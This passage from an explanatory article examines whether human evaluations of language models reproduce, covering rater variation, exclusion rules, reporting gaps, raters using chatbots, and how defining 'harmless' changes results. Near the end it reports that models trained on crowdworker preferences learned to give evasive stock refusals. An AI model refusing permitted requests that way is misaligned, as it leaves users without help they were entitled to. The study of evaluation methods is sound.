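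CV* misleads here in a different way. MemSum's average rank moved by only 0.11 between the original and the first repeat. After the shift to zero, though, the scores are 0.38 and 0.27, and a gap of 0.11 on a mean of 0.325 gives a CV* of about 34, which counts as poor. If the researchers had given the better summary a 2 and the other a 1, the same judgments would have produced scores of 1.62 and 1.73, and a CV* of 16 after the same shift. In the most extreme case, from 2024, the number of repetitions counted in a system's output was zero in one study and nine in the repeat. Whenever one of two scores is zero, CV* is 199.40, whatever the other score is.

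This matters for any criterion on which failures are rare. If one group of raters judges 2% of a model's answers harmful and another judges 4% harmful, CV* is 66. If the researchers instead report the percentage judged harmless, the scores are 98% and 96%, and CV* is 2.

### Which studies repeat well

The ReproNLP events of 2023 to 2025 produced results for 26 experiments from 18 papers, counting each criterion separately. Belz and colleagues compare these results and report that reproducibility tended to be better when there were more raters, when raters had few answers to choose from, when the task was easy, and when raters compared outputs instead of rating each alone.

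The number of raters is the best-supported explanation. Of the 14 experiments with at least seven raters, 13 had a CV* below 23. Of the 11 with fewer, eight had a CV* above 25, and the other three all come from a single paper. One experiment fits neither group because its original had four raters and one repeat had 35. A plausible mechanism is that a single strict or careless rater supplies half of the ratings when there are two raters, but has little effect when there are 100.

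Seven of the nine experiments with a CV* below 11 offered at most three possible answers. (Belz and colleagues write "seven of the eight", but their table contains nine.) The experiments by August and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues reproduced poorly even though the first offered only "yes" and "no" and the second only two ranks.

The evidence on difficulty is weaker, because the overview does not rate the difficulty of the 26 experiments, and it is easy to call a task hard after a repeat has gone badly. Belz and colleagues cite Reif and colleagues' question about meaning as a demanding task that repeated poorly, but Hosking and Lapata's raters also judged meaning, with excellent results. The two worst values in the table, 85 and 150, come from experiments in which raters counted errors. Counting alone cannot be the cause. The 85 is for counts of facts that contradicted a set of data,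 and the same raters also counted the facts that the data supported, on the same form, with a CV* of 12. Contradicted facts were rare and supported ones common, so much of the difference probably arises because the counts of contradicted facts were at the low end of the scale.

The last tendency has the most obvious practical use, because it seems to favour pairwise comparisons over absolute ratings. The mean CV* was 16.35 for the 11 experiments with relative judgments (comparisons and rankings) and 23.06 for the 10 with absolute ratings. The other five experiments asked for counts or labels.

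The evidence for a gap between relative judgments and absolute ratings is weak. If the experiments are treated as independent, the difference of 6.7 has a standard error of about 7, so chance could easily have produced it. Two very poor results pull up the average for absolute ratings, and the median is actually higher for relative judgments (20.5) than for absolute ratings (18.2). One of the relative experiments, on synthetic voices, has a CV* of 15 only because the organisers assumed that someone had swapped the systems' labels. Without that assumption, it is 41.

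The number of raters also differs between the two groups. Nine of the 11 relative experiments had at least seven raters, but only two of the 10 absolute ones did. Separating the experiments by number of raters reverses the result:

| Mean CV* (number of experiments) | Relative judgments | Absolute ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more raters | 13.1 (9) | 7.0 (2) |
| Fewer than seven raters | 31.0 (2) | 27.1 (8) |
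| All | 16.4 (11) | 23.1 (10) |

Two of these cells contain only two experiments each, which is too few to support preferring absolute ratings. But the table does show that larger groups of raters could entirely explain the advantage of relative judgments in the overall averages.

CV* is also a doubtful measure for this comparison. In pairwise comparisons, every win for one system is a loss for another, so the scores from −100 to +100 add up to about zero, and after the shift their mean is always about 100. Strict raters therefore cannot lower all the scores, as they did in Yao and colleagues' study, and the systems cannot all score near the bottom of the scale.

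Whether the systems keep their order is a fairer test. In the repeats that ReproHum's laboratories carried out for the 2024 and 2025 events, on average 78% of system pairs kept their order under relative judgments and 74% under absolute ratings, which is no real difference. These repeats therefore give little support for preferring pairwise comparisons.

### Language models as tie-breakers

Running a third repeat is the obvious way to address a contradiction between two, but it costs money. Huidrom and Belz (2025) tried using language models as judges instead, in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*. They took five experiments from three papers. For each experiment, one repeat had matched the original and the other had not. The sharpest disagreement was over reports of basketball games. Human raters in the original and the first repeat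 ranked a simple template-based program last for coherence, conciseness and grammar, while those in the second repeat ranked it first on all three.

Huidrom and Belz gave 12 groups of three or four models nearly the same instructions as the human raters, and combined each group's answers the way the original researchers had combined the raters' answers. On four of the five experiments, the groups' scores correlated strongly with one another, with the original human scores, and with the scores from the human repeat that had matched the original. The results for grammar were less clear, with correlations to the original of 0.70 and 0.83.

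They also use the pattern of disagreement to suggest what may have gone wrong. For a set of meeting summaries by Feng and colleagues, scores from the outlying repeat had almost no correlation with the other scores, which could happen if a coding error had matched scores to the wrong summaries. For the basketball reports, the outlying scores were negatively correlated with the others on two criteria, which could happen if someone had reversed a sign. These suggestions are perhaps the most useful outcome, because the laboratories can check their files for such errors.

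The models' judgments deserve less weight as evidence of which repeat is right. The nine groups that scored the meeting summaries all drew on the same six models, so their agreement does not count as nine independent confirmations. Their high correlations with the original ratings also depend heavily on one easy judgment. People wrote one of the seven sets of summaries, and both the original raters and the models scored it far higher than the rest. Without that set, the correlation between the original ratings and those of the best-matching group falls from 0.97 to 0.57. Developers who compare two versions of a chatbot face the harder task of telling similar systems apart.

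When Belz and colleagues applied the method to the 2025 results, it gave a clear answer for one of the three studies. On August and colleagues' definitions, the models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85%, in line with the original. On Reif and colleagues' sentences, they matched the original on 10 of 15 pairs and the repeat on 9. On Gu and colleagues' summaries, the models' results agreed with the original and the first repeat, but MemSum's lead was only 0.02 of a rank, too small to be conclusive. According to the overview, a repeat with an unusual result is not necessarily a bad one, because its raters may have been an unusual sample.

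Another worry is that recent models may have been trained on the original papers' published results, since those papers date from 2020 to 2022. In a companion paper, *Ask Me Like I'm Human*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) acknowledge that it is hard to predict whether a language model will judge well in a new setting unless human judgments are available for comparison.

Using AI models to decide which of two conflicting human studies to believe is also partly circular when the studies are about alignment. Developers already use automated graders, and human judgment studies are partly meant to check those graders. The studies can't serve as that check if similar models decide which of them to believe. And when two groups of raters disagree because they hold different values, both studies may be correct, and a model's rating would only add a third view.

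### From summaries to alignment

None of the 26 experiments asked raters about harm. The closest criterion comes from a study by Gabriel and colleagues, in which raters judged whether three systems' guesses about the intent of a news headline's writer were socially acceptable. Raters found 75.3%, 74.7% and 74.7% of the systems' outputs acceptable in the original study, and 68.7%, 68.3% and 65.3% in the repeat. The mean CV* of 10.46 is close to good, but the systems' original scores were almost equal, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a real difference in acceptability would survive a repeat. Belz reports that when the same laboratory repeated the study's ratings of overall quality, mean CV* was 44.83 and the ranking of the three systems reversed, so a successful repeat for one criterion does not ensure the same for another in the same study.

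The drop of six to nine percentage points is larger than the five-point gain in safe answers that Yuan and colleagues reported for GPT-5 Thinking over o3. This does not invalidate their comparison, because the same raters judged both models. But a published figure such as "90% safe" could easily be several points higher or lower with other raters.

ReproHum's repeats are in one way an easy test, because the laboratories usually showed new raters the same outputs as in the original study. A claim that a model is better aligned is about its general behavior, so it also has to hold for new prompts and newly generated answers, which add more variation. The project also excluded studies that needed doctors or similar specialists, so it offers no direct evidence about evaluations like OpenAI's review by clinicians. Trained experts might be more consistent than the raters in these repeats.

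The closest parallel to a search for undesired responses is probably the count of contradicted facts in Puduppully and Lapata's study of basketball reports. Raters compared sentences with the game's statistics and counted the facts that the statistics contradicted. Belz and Thomson list the average counts, which can be used to calculate the kind of relative reduction that OpenAI published. Puduppully and Lapata's own system had 70% fewer contradictions than one rival in the original study, 19% fewer in the first repeat and 72% fewer in the second. The difference was statistically significant in the original but not in the first repeat.

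The likely reason is that the raters in the first repeat saw contradictions nearly everywhere. They counted an average of 1.5 even in reports written by people, where the original raters had counted 0.07. False alarms add about the same amount to every system's count, so the relative difference between systems shrinks. Belz and Thomson point out that people disagree about what counts as a numerical fact in these reports unless researchers give them specific instructions.

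Of the alignment studies described so far, InstructGPT's is more likely to hold up if repeated. Its win rate of 85%, from about 40 raters, is far from the near-ties whose order reversed in ReproHum's repeats, and its second group of raters amounts to a small repeat of the study. OpenAI's clinicians gave absolute judgments on what may be a rare kind of failure, so clinicians with a lower threshold for "undesired" might find reductions much smaller than 39–52%, even if they also preferred the new model. OpenAI could test this by having a second group of clinicians judge the same 1,800 responses.

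## Mistakes in running, excluding and reporting

A repeat can contradict the original study because the raters differ or because someone made a mistake in either study. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) lists mistakes in the first six experiments that ReproHum selected for repetition. It reports at least one in every experiment, whereas an earlier count had found flaws in five of the six.

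### Wrong files, lost errors and mistyped scores

Thomson and colleagues disguise most of their examples as summaries of basketball games, so that readers cannot identify the papers. In one experiment, raters marked factual errors, and a program recorded each error by game and sentence. When a sentence contained two errors, the second overwrote the first. Such a bug favours systems that make several errors in the same sentence. A system with three errors in each of three sentences would get a count of 3 instead of 9, the same as a system with one error in each.

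Another paper came with a script for preparing the outputs that raters would compare. One line named the wrong file, so the script showed one system's outputs twice and never showed another's. The researchers said they introduced the error while documenting their code after the experiment. If so, it did not affect their own results, but a laboratory that used the published script would have rated the wrong outputs. It would probably have reported that the two systems were equally good, a result unlikely to raise suspicion.

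The interface in a third experiment made it easy to enter scores incorrectly. Raters had to count the sentences in a text themselves and type all their scores into one cell, as a list such as "2,2". Some typed two scores for a text with three sentences, so there is no way to know which sentence they missed.

Researchers also made mistakes when writing up their studies. One paper reported 50 inputs for each of two conditions, but its researchers had selected only 25 for each. With half the data, the margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide as readers would assume. Another paper gave different figures for the same system's performance in its text and in a chart.

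Six experiments are a small sample, and because the papers are anonymous, readers cannot check which conclusions depended on a flaw. But Thomson and colleagues think it unreasonable to assume that researchers who did not share their materials made fewer mistakes.

### How an exclusion rule can create agreement

Researchers sometimes have good reason to exclude raters, such as those who click at random. But choosing whom to exclude after seeing the ratings is risky. In one ReproHum paper, researchers removed raters whose answers seemed too far from what they expected, without recording what counted as too far. In another, researchers kept the full ratings of only one rater, whom they considered the most experienced.

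Even a fixed rule can do damage. In one study, four raters scored the fluency of each sentence, and the researchers dropped every rating more than one median absolute deviation (MAD) from the sentence's median. The MAD is the median distance between the ratings and their own median:

$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}\left(|x_i - \text{median}(x)|\right)$$

Thomson and colleagues illustrate the rule with three sentences, rated from 0 to 2. (Their table lists mean distances instead of medians, but the same ratings drop out.)

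| Sentence | Ratings | Median | MAD | Ratings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, 1 |

The rule removes three of the 12 ratings, and Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scales rises from −0.20 to −0.01. The raters disagree most about the second sentence, but the rule removes none of its ratings because the median absolute deviation (MAD) grows with the disagreement. The standard cut-off of three MADs would remove nothing here, and Thomson and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to look for outliers among four numbers at all.

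The effect is much larger over a whole study. If four raters picked 0, 1 or 2 at random for thousands of sentences, alpha would be 0. The one-MAD rule would remove 22% of their ratings and raise alpha to about 0.53, which readers would take for moderate agreement.

In a study of harm, the rule could also change the result. If three raters score an answer 0 for harm and a fourth scores it 2 because they noticed a dangerous instruction, the MAD is 0 and the rule excludes the 2.

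Thomson and colleagues discovered the rule only because they had the raw ratings and could not reproduce the published figures from them. Readers of most papers cannot make this check. In *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, Thomson and Belz (2024) examined 20 papers whose authors had shared materials for repeating their experiments. In six, the researchers had excluded responses without recording how. For most of the others, Thomson and Belz could not tell whether the researchers had excluded anyone.

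### What papers leave out

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured such gaps on a larger scale. They checked 284 papers against 20 reporting criteria. The papers came from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and in each one people had judged long texts written by language models. Twenty-six of the papers were about safety and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Mei and colleagues expect most studies to report 15 or 16 of the criteria, but the median paper reported 7, and only five papers reported more than 13.

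| Information | Share of papers that give it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines for raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Method of settling disagreements | 31% |
| Any procedure for ensuring the quality of ratings | 22% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | under 10% |
| Filtering of ratings | 6% |
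| Power analysis (a calculation of the sample size needed) | 0% |

Among papers that gave the numbers, the median study had three raters and 170 items.

The coders gave a paper credit for any information on a point, adequate or not, so the real gaps are probably wider. But they used the same label for "not reported" and "not applicable", so the 6% figure for filtering cannot be used to tell studies that kept every rating from studies that dropped some without saying so.

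The coders' agreement was only moderate. On five trial papers, three coders matched the lead researchers' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Mei and colleagues later give different figures for yes-or-no questions, 73% and 0.54, in a sample paragraph they offer as a template for good reporting. Thomson and colleagues had found the same kind of mismatch elsewhere. Individual percentages in the table could easily be off by several points, but an error of that size would not change the general picture, especially for power analysis, which none of the papers used.

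### Raters who pass the task to a language model

A newer problem is that paid raters can ask a chatbot for their answers. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that multiple contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this.

When raters consult a model, its suggestions can influence the labels later used to evaluate it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compares labels from people working alone with labels from people who saw GPT-4's suggestions. The same model, GPT-4, had an F1 score of 0.47 against the first set and 0.79 against the second. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures here how well the model's labels match people's. Everyone in the second group saw suggestions, so the distortion in an ordinary study depends on how many raters consult a model.

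Older estimates of AI use, at a third or more, came from summarising tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. The best recent estimate is that ChatGPT supplied part of the response in only 1.0% of study submissions (95% interval 0.7% to 1.3%). It comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, to 712,930 submissions. Of the workers, 68% had used ChatGPT at least once, but just 5% accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

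The true rate could be higher or lower. Three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose records Sehgal and colleagues did not have, so the figure could miss some AI use. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly, which probably raises the figure. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and careful comparison of chatbot answers may well be both long and well paid.

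Rates of suspected language model use differ greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey, with several open-ended questions, on Prolific and MTurk in summer 2025. They suspected four of 50 Prolific participants (8%) and 41 of 49 MTurk participants (84%) of using a language model.

Suppose that two models are equally good and that raters hand a share $c$ of the comparisons to a language model that always picks the newer one. The newer model's win rate is then $0.5 + 0.5c$, which is 50.5% at Sehgal and colleagues' rate, 54% at 8% and 92% at 84%. Even under this extreme assumption, the average effect on Prolific is small. But in a study with three raters, the median in Mei and colleagues' sample, a single rater who hands over every comparison raises the win rate to 67%.

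Detection of raters' AI use works worst for the kinds of responses that human judgment studies collect. Xu and Malkin relied mainly on records of copying and pasting, but a rater who clicks "answer A" pastes nothing. More than half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, while Prolific's detector covers only open questions. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions explicitly forbade AI and a payment decision was recorded.

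For written answers, Xu and Malkin also had two researchers guess which participants had used a model. Copying records or participants' admissions supported 80% of the researchers' suspicions. But nobody knew for certain who had used a model, so both methods could be wrong about the same participants. Asking participants directly didn't help on Prolific, because everyone there denied using AI.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI use, most often from the writing style or unusually fast completion. Fast completion is a doubtful sign, since the participants Xu and Malkin suspected took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes against six), although this could be due to chance. More than half of the 44 researchers discarded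 the suspect answers. Unless they had chosen their criteria in advance, this was also ad hoc exclusion.

Attempts to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use it, they detected no use among 50 people, but the drop from four cases to none could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk went badly, with 29% of participants giving useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 14% sending no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the survey's monitoring.

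*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who consult a chatbot from AI agents that complete whole studies by themselves. Agents still seem rare. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which covers 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, puts them at 1% or less of respondents on every platform except MTurk, where the detector flagged 11–16%. Even the respondents flagged on MTurk looked more like old-fashioned scripts than language models.

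In a pilot, a detector built by Prolific correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). But Prolific also funded the study and employs two of its authors. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who earlier showed that AI could get past survey checks, objects that outsiders cannot verify the result without access to the tool.

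### Catching mistakes

Thomson and colleagues suggest remedies for the flaws they found. A short test to check that all the outputs in a comparison differ would have caught the wrong file. Drop-down menus prevent mistyped lists, and a second researcher who reads the code may spot a bug like the one that lost errors. A pilot, in which a few people take the study first, can expose a confusing interface. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect ratings, sets the exclusion rule before anyone knows what it will favour. Thomson and colleagues support these measures with examples and do not compare studies that used them with studies that did not.

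Thomson and Belz propose writing the whole analysis in advance and testing it on invented ratings. In their demonstration, random ratings produced an alpha of 0.01 and no significant difference between systems, as they should. The same test would have revealed the problem with the one-MAD rule, because random ratings would have produced an alpha of about 0.5.

There is better evidence for sharing raw data, at least as a way of finding mistakes. Thomson and colleagues cite Carlisle's review of medical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, which found flaws in 44% of the trials for which data on individual patients were available and in 2% of the others. The journal may have asked for data when it was already suspicious, which could explain part of this gap. Of the 20 papers that Thomson and Belz examined, 12 came with the raters' responses, but only four of those included the code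 that turned responses into results.

Peer review is a weak check on these mistakes. Reiter, in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, points out that reviewers usually don't see the code or the interface and don't have time to check data files. Researchers who take more care therefore gain little when they submit a paper.

OpenAI's report on its clinicians left the questions in the Human Evaluation Datasheet largely unanswered. The datasheet also covers the exclusion of responses, so a reader of a completed form could question a one-MAD rule. The form would not reveal a wrong file name, because the researcher filling it in would believe the file was right.

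Mei and colleagues object that researchers complete datasheets and conference checklists without outside validation, and that reviewers rarely audit the answers. They used a language model to code 1,891 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found little change in how often papers reported the details that the model could code reliably. The forms may still be useful, since reporting might have been worse without them. Preregistration needs auditing too, because a published exclusion rule constrains researchers only if someone checks whether they followed it.

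## How the definition of the criterion changes the verdict

Even a study that avoids all these mistakes can mislead if its raters judged something other than what readers assume. Words such as "fluent", "helpful" and "harmless" each cover several qualities, and a model may be better than another on one of those qualities but worse on a different one.

### One word, several measurements

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers with human evaluations, published at specialist conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations and used 204 names for the criteria they measured. Many names were synonyms, and Howcroft and colleagues reduced them to 71 distinct criteria. Some names also had several meanings. "Fluency" had 15, some of them combinations of two or three criteria, and "readability"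 had 10. The papers didn't define the criterion for 279 of the 478 evaluations, and for 311 they left out the question raters answered.

The figure of 15 is approximate, because the researchers had to judge what each study had measured. When nine of them separately classified the criteria in a set of test papers, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.12, rising to 0.25 among the five who agreed best. They improved their instructions before the final count but report no further test of agreement. If specialists could not reliably tell what a criterion meant after studying the paper, most readers probably can't either.

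Chatbot research has the same problem. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) found more than 27 criteria in use. One paper defined "fluent" as grammatically correct, while another gave "readability" that definition. Four years after Howcroft's review, Belz, Mille and colleagues reported in *QCET* that the names and definitions of criteria still differed widely.

*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares how three papers from 2020 explained "fluency". The first explanation was only "judging the question fluency", the second was "grammatical and syntactically well-formed", and the third was that a text "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic". The sentence "The square has three corners" would do well on the second definition and badly on the third.

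Belz and colleagues' taxonomy contains 111 criteria. They classify an evaluation by what makes a system better under it, and they determine this from the question that raters answered, even when the paper's own label differs. For example, raters in one study of "naturalness" judged whether a native speaker could have produced the text, so Belz and colleagues class it as a study of native-speaker likeness.

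They sort criteria by three properties. The first is the type of quality. *Correctness* concerns errors that raters can count, so a text with no errors gets the highest mark. *Goodness* has no such ceiling, since even a fluent text could usually be more fluent. A *feature*, such as length or formality, is desirable in some settings and undesirable in others. The second property is whether raters judge a text's form, its content or both. The third is whether they judge the text on its own or against the input (as when they compare a summary with its source), a set of reference answers, or something outside the system, such as whether a user completes a task. The datasheet by Shimorina and Belz asks researchers to record all three properties for each criterion.

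The taxonomy leaves social, legal and ethical criteria to others, so it has no entry for harmlessness. Its distinctions still apply to alignment:

| Word | A question for raters | Type of quality | Judged against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Does the answer contain insults or dangerous instructions? | Correctness | The answer alone |
| Harmless | How well does the answer protect the user and other people? | Goodness | The user's situation |
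| Helpful | Does the answer include everything the user asked for? | Correctness | The request |
| Helpful | How much better off does the answer leave the user? | Goodness | The user's situation |
| Honest | Are the answer's statements true? | Correctness | Outside facts |
| Honest | How well does the answer convey what is uncertain? | Goodness | Outside evidence |

When Ouyang and colleagues replaced the question of whether an answer was "potentially harmful" with questions about specific faults, they changed which answers could score well on harmlessness. A bare refusal can get a perfect score on the new questions because it contains almost nothing to fault.

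### Two definitions of "harmless"

Suppose a user asks what to put in the food of a neighbour's dog to stop it barking at night. One model replies, "I can't help with that." Another replies, "I won't suggest anything, because many human medicines can kill a dog. Keep a record of the barking and talk to your neighbour. If that fails, contact the local council."

Which reply is more harmless depends on the definition:

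1. The more harmless answer contains less that could offend anyone or help anyone do harm.
2. The more harmless answer makes harm less likely, and an evasive answer, one that gives the user no reason and no alternative, falls short.

The short refusal is better under the first definition, because the longer reply tells a malicious user that human medicines can poison a dog. The longer reply is better under the second, because it gives someone who has not thought it through a reason to stop and another way to deal with the noise. The first definition suits a developer who is mainly worried about deliberate misuse, and the second suits one who expects most users to be tired or upset.

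The effect on a win rate can be large. Suppose an old model refuses bluntly and a new one explains itself on a share $e$ of the prompts, while raters split evenly on all the others. The new model's win rate is then

$$0.5(1-e) \text{ by the first definition and } 0.5(1+e) \text{ by the second.}$$

If $e$ is 30%, the new model loses with 35% or wins with 65%, depending on the definition of the criterion, even though the outputs are the same and no rater has made a mistake.

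Anthropic's researchers changed their definition in a similar way in 2022. In their earlier study of a helpful and harmless assistant, they had simply asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless response. The workers often preferred evasive responses, so the model learned to give stock refusals. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for training a model to decline harmful requests but explain why. The model revises its own answers according to a short list of written principles, and AI judgments based on such principles then replace human labels for harmlessness.

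For the new comparisons, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to "choose the more nuanced, transparent and thoughtful response over the more evasive response" when both were similarly harmless. The researchers compared the new models with two older kinds of Anthropic model, one trained only to be helpful and the other trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The gap in harmlessness between the two older kinds was much smaller than in the earlier study. Bai and colleagues believe the new instruction raised the scores of the helpful-only model and lowered those of the other, which was more evasive.

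That explanation is plausible, but it was not tested by having the same people judge the same outputs under both instructions. The crowdworkers also came from a different company, and Anthropic had improved the underlying models in the meantime.

Two measurements of one model give stronger evidence that the definition mattered. In the crowdworkers' comparisons, the model trained on both kinds of human judgment did worse on harmlessness late in its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive. On a separate harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, which did not penalize evasion, the same model became less harmful as training went on. These scores are limited evidence because a language model predicted them, and only for 64 hand-picked prompts. Still, a developer could have reported that further training made the model safer or less safe, depending on which measurement it used.

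The new instruction also affects the main result, that crowdworkers preferred the new models to the one trained on human labels for harmlessness. Those labels were collected under the old instruction and, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, probably rewarded evasion. The older model was therefore judged by a different definition of "harmless" from the one it was trained on. The comparison shows which model better fitted what Anthropic wanted by the end of 2022. It is weaker evidence that AI feedback trains harmless models better than human feedback does, because human labels collected under the new instruction might have worked just as well.

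Developers still have to decide how to score replies that are safe but unhelpful. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues collected separate judgments of safety and helpfulness, so a blunt refusal could receive full marks for safety but lose on helpfulness, and readers can see both results. But their raters had no policy to follow, so some may have marked evasive answers down for safety as well. OpenAI's 2025 report on sensitive conversations is less clear. Without the rubric, readers can't tell whether clinicians counted a reply that gave only a crisis line number as "desirable".

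### Overall preference, short definition or detailed rubric

Researchers can ask raters which answer they prefer overall, give them a short definition of one quality, or give them a rubric describing what to look for. Instructions can also fall between these levels of detail. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) gives automated graders five versions of the grammaticality criterion, from a bare statement that the text should be "grammatical" to a description of what earns each score.

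Asking for an overall preference leaves each rater to decide how much each quality counts. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers disagree about whether this is wise. Some favour overall judgments because ratings of supposedly separate qualities are often highly correlated, which suggests that people have trouble telling them apart. Others, including Hastie and Belz, consider overall success too abstract to judge directly and would rate separate criteria, then weight them by importance.

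Weighting is also difficult because a quality may matter only up to a point. Van der Lee and colleagues give the example of two texts that convey their message equally well even though one is more fluent, because both are fluent enough. Harmlessness may need a similar threshold. In a weighted average, enough helpfulness could make up for a dangerous instruction, a trade-off few developers would accept. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by telling raters which qualities to prioritize, but each rater still had to decide when a risk was serious enough to outweigh an answer's usefulness.

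A randomised experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the instructions can affect agreement. It split 60 people into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Question | Further instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
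| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters given the short definition did no better than raters asked for their personal opinion. The posts that divided one group also tended to divide the other, so Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little guidance fall back on their own views. A one- or two-sentence definition of "harmless" may have just as little effect.

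The table's figures also show that the rarer label, presumably "hateful", made up about a fifth of all answers in the first two groups and about 17% in the group with detailed guidelines. So the guidelines barely changed how often people used the label, but they led people to use it for the same posts as one another. A comparison of two models could still come out differently, because the posts that everyone now labelled hateful might come mostly from one model.

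High agreement does not mean that a rubric captures quality, however. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers that were meant to differ in depth, precision, nuance and three other qualities. Each lawyer alternated between scoring the answers to one task with an expert's rubric and choosing between pairs of answers to the next task by overall preference.

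The lawyers' preferences matched the intended order in 66.9% of pairs, compared with 54.2% for their rubric scores, with ties counted as half. The difference is 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). The median time was 1.9 minutes for a preference and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. The rubrics awarded points for particular elements of structure, style and substance, and answers from different levels received the same points on a given element about three-quarters of the time. A lawyer might notice that one answer's reasoning was deeper but have nowhere on the form to record it.

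These results don't establish that overall preference is the better measure. The lawyers compared answers in one condition and scored them one at a time in the other, so the conditions differed in more than the wording of the criterion. The intended order is also only one definition of quality, based on six qualities that the rubrics were not written to measure. In addition, better answers were usually longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the above-chance preference for better answers. If that applied to the whole study, removing that share would cut the match with the intended order from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubrics' result. Some of the extra length may reflect real quality, since a careful legal answer has more exceptions to cover.

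### When raters fill in the definition themselves

Repeats of published studies show how raters interpret a vague criterion. Li, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0033-3*, repeated another part of August and colleagues' study of scientific definitions, this time on fluency. Two new raters scored the same 300 definitions from 1 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, against 0.63 in the original, and all three systems received lower scores:

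| System | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| SVM-Reranker | 3.71 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| DExpert | 2.33 | 1.81 |

Li and colleagues attribute part of the drop in agreement to the concept of fluency itself. One rater called it very ambiguous and had counted factual accuracy as part of it, although the original researchers measured accuracy separately. Both raters also mentioned stray punctuation in definitions that otherwise read well, and nobody knows how the original raters treated it. Agreement may also have been higher in the original study because its raters had some training and one of them was an author of the paper.

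The ranking stayed the same even though the fluency ratings partly reflected accuracy. Mixing the two can reverse a ranking only if the more fluent system is also the less accurate one, as could easily be the case with a chatbot that writes well but makes things up.

Published instructions may omit part of a criterion's definition. In the original study by Reif and colleagues, raters judged how much of a sentence's meaning survived after a program had made it more positive, ignoring the change in tone. They first practised on ten examples and could ask questions. *ReproHum #0669-08* (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study with six people from Prolific, who read essentially the same guidelines but had no practice session. Agreement among them was low, with an alpha of only 0.10, and this was the repeat in which the Paraphrase system fell from first place to last.

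Onderková and colleagues suspect that the missing session contributed, because the task is counterintuitive. This is hard to confirm because the original study used professional raters and did not report their agreement. People may also expect more of AI now than they did in 2021. If the session did matter, anyone who repeats a study from its written guidelines alone is using a less complete definition of the criterion than the original raters had. Even with practice, raters may disagree, as the psychiatrists did after 90 minutes with a shared rubric.

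### Who decides what counts as aligned

A detailed rubric can raise agreement among raters by leaving them less to decide. Clinicians would agree almost perfectly on whether a reply to a suicidal user includes a crisis line number, but much less on whether it shows understanding. If the rubric gave credit only for the number, scores would be reliable, but a cold reply that included it would get full marks.

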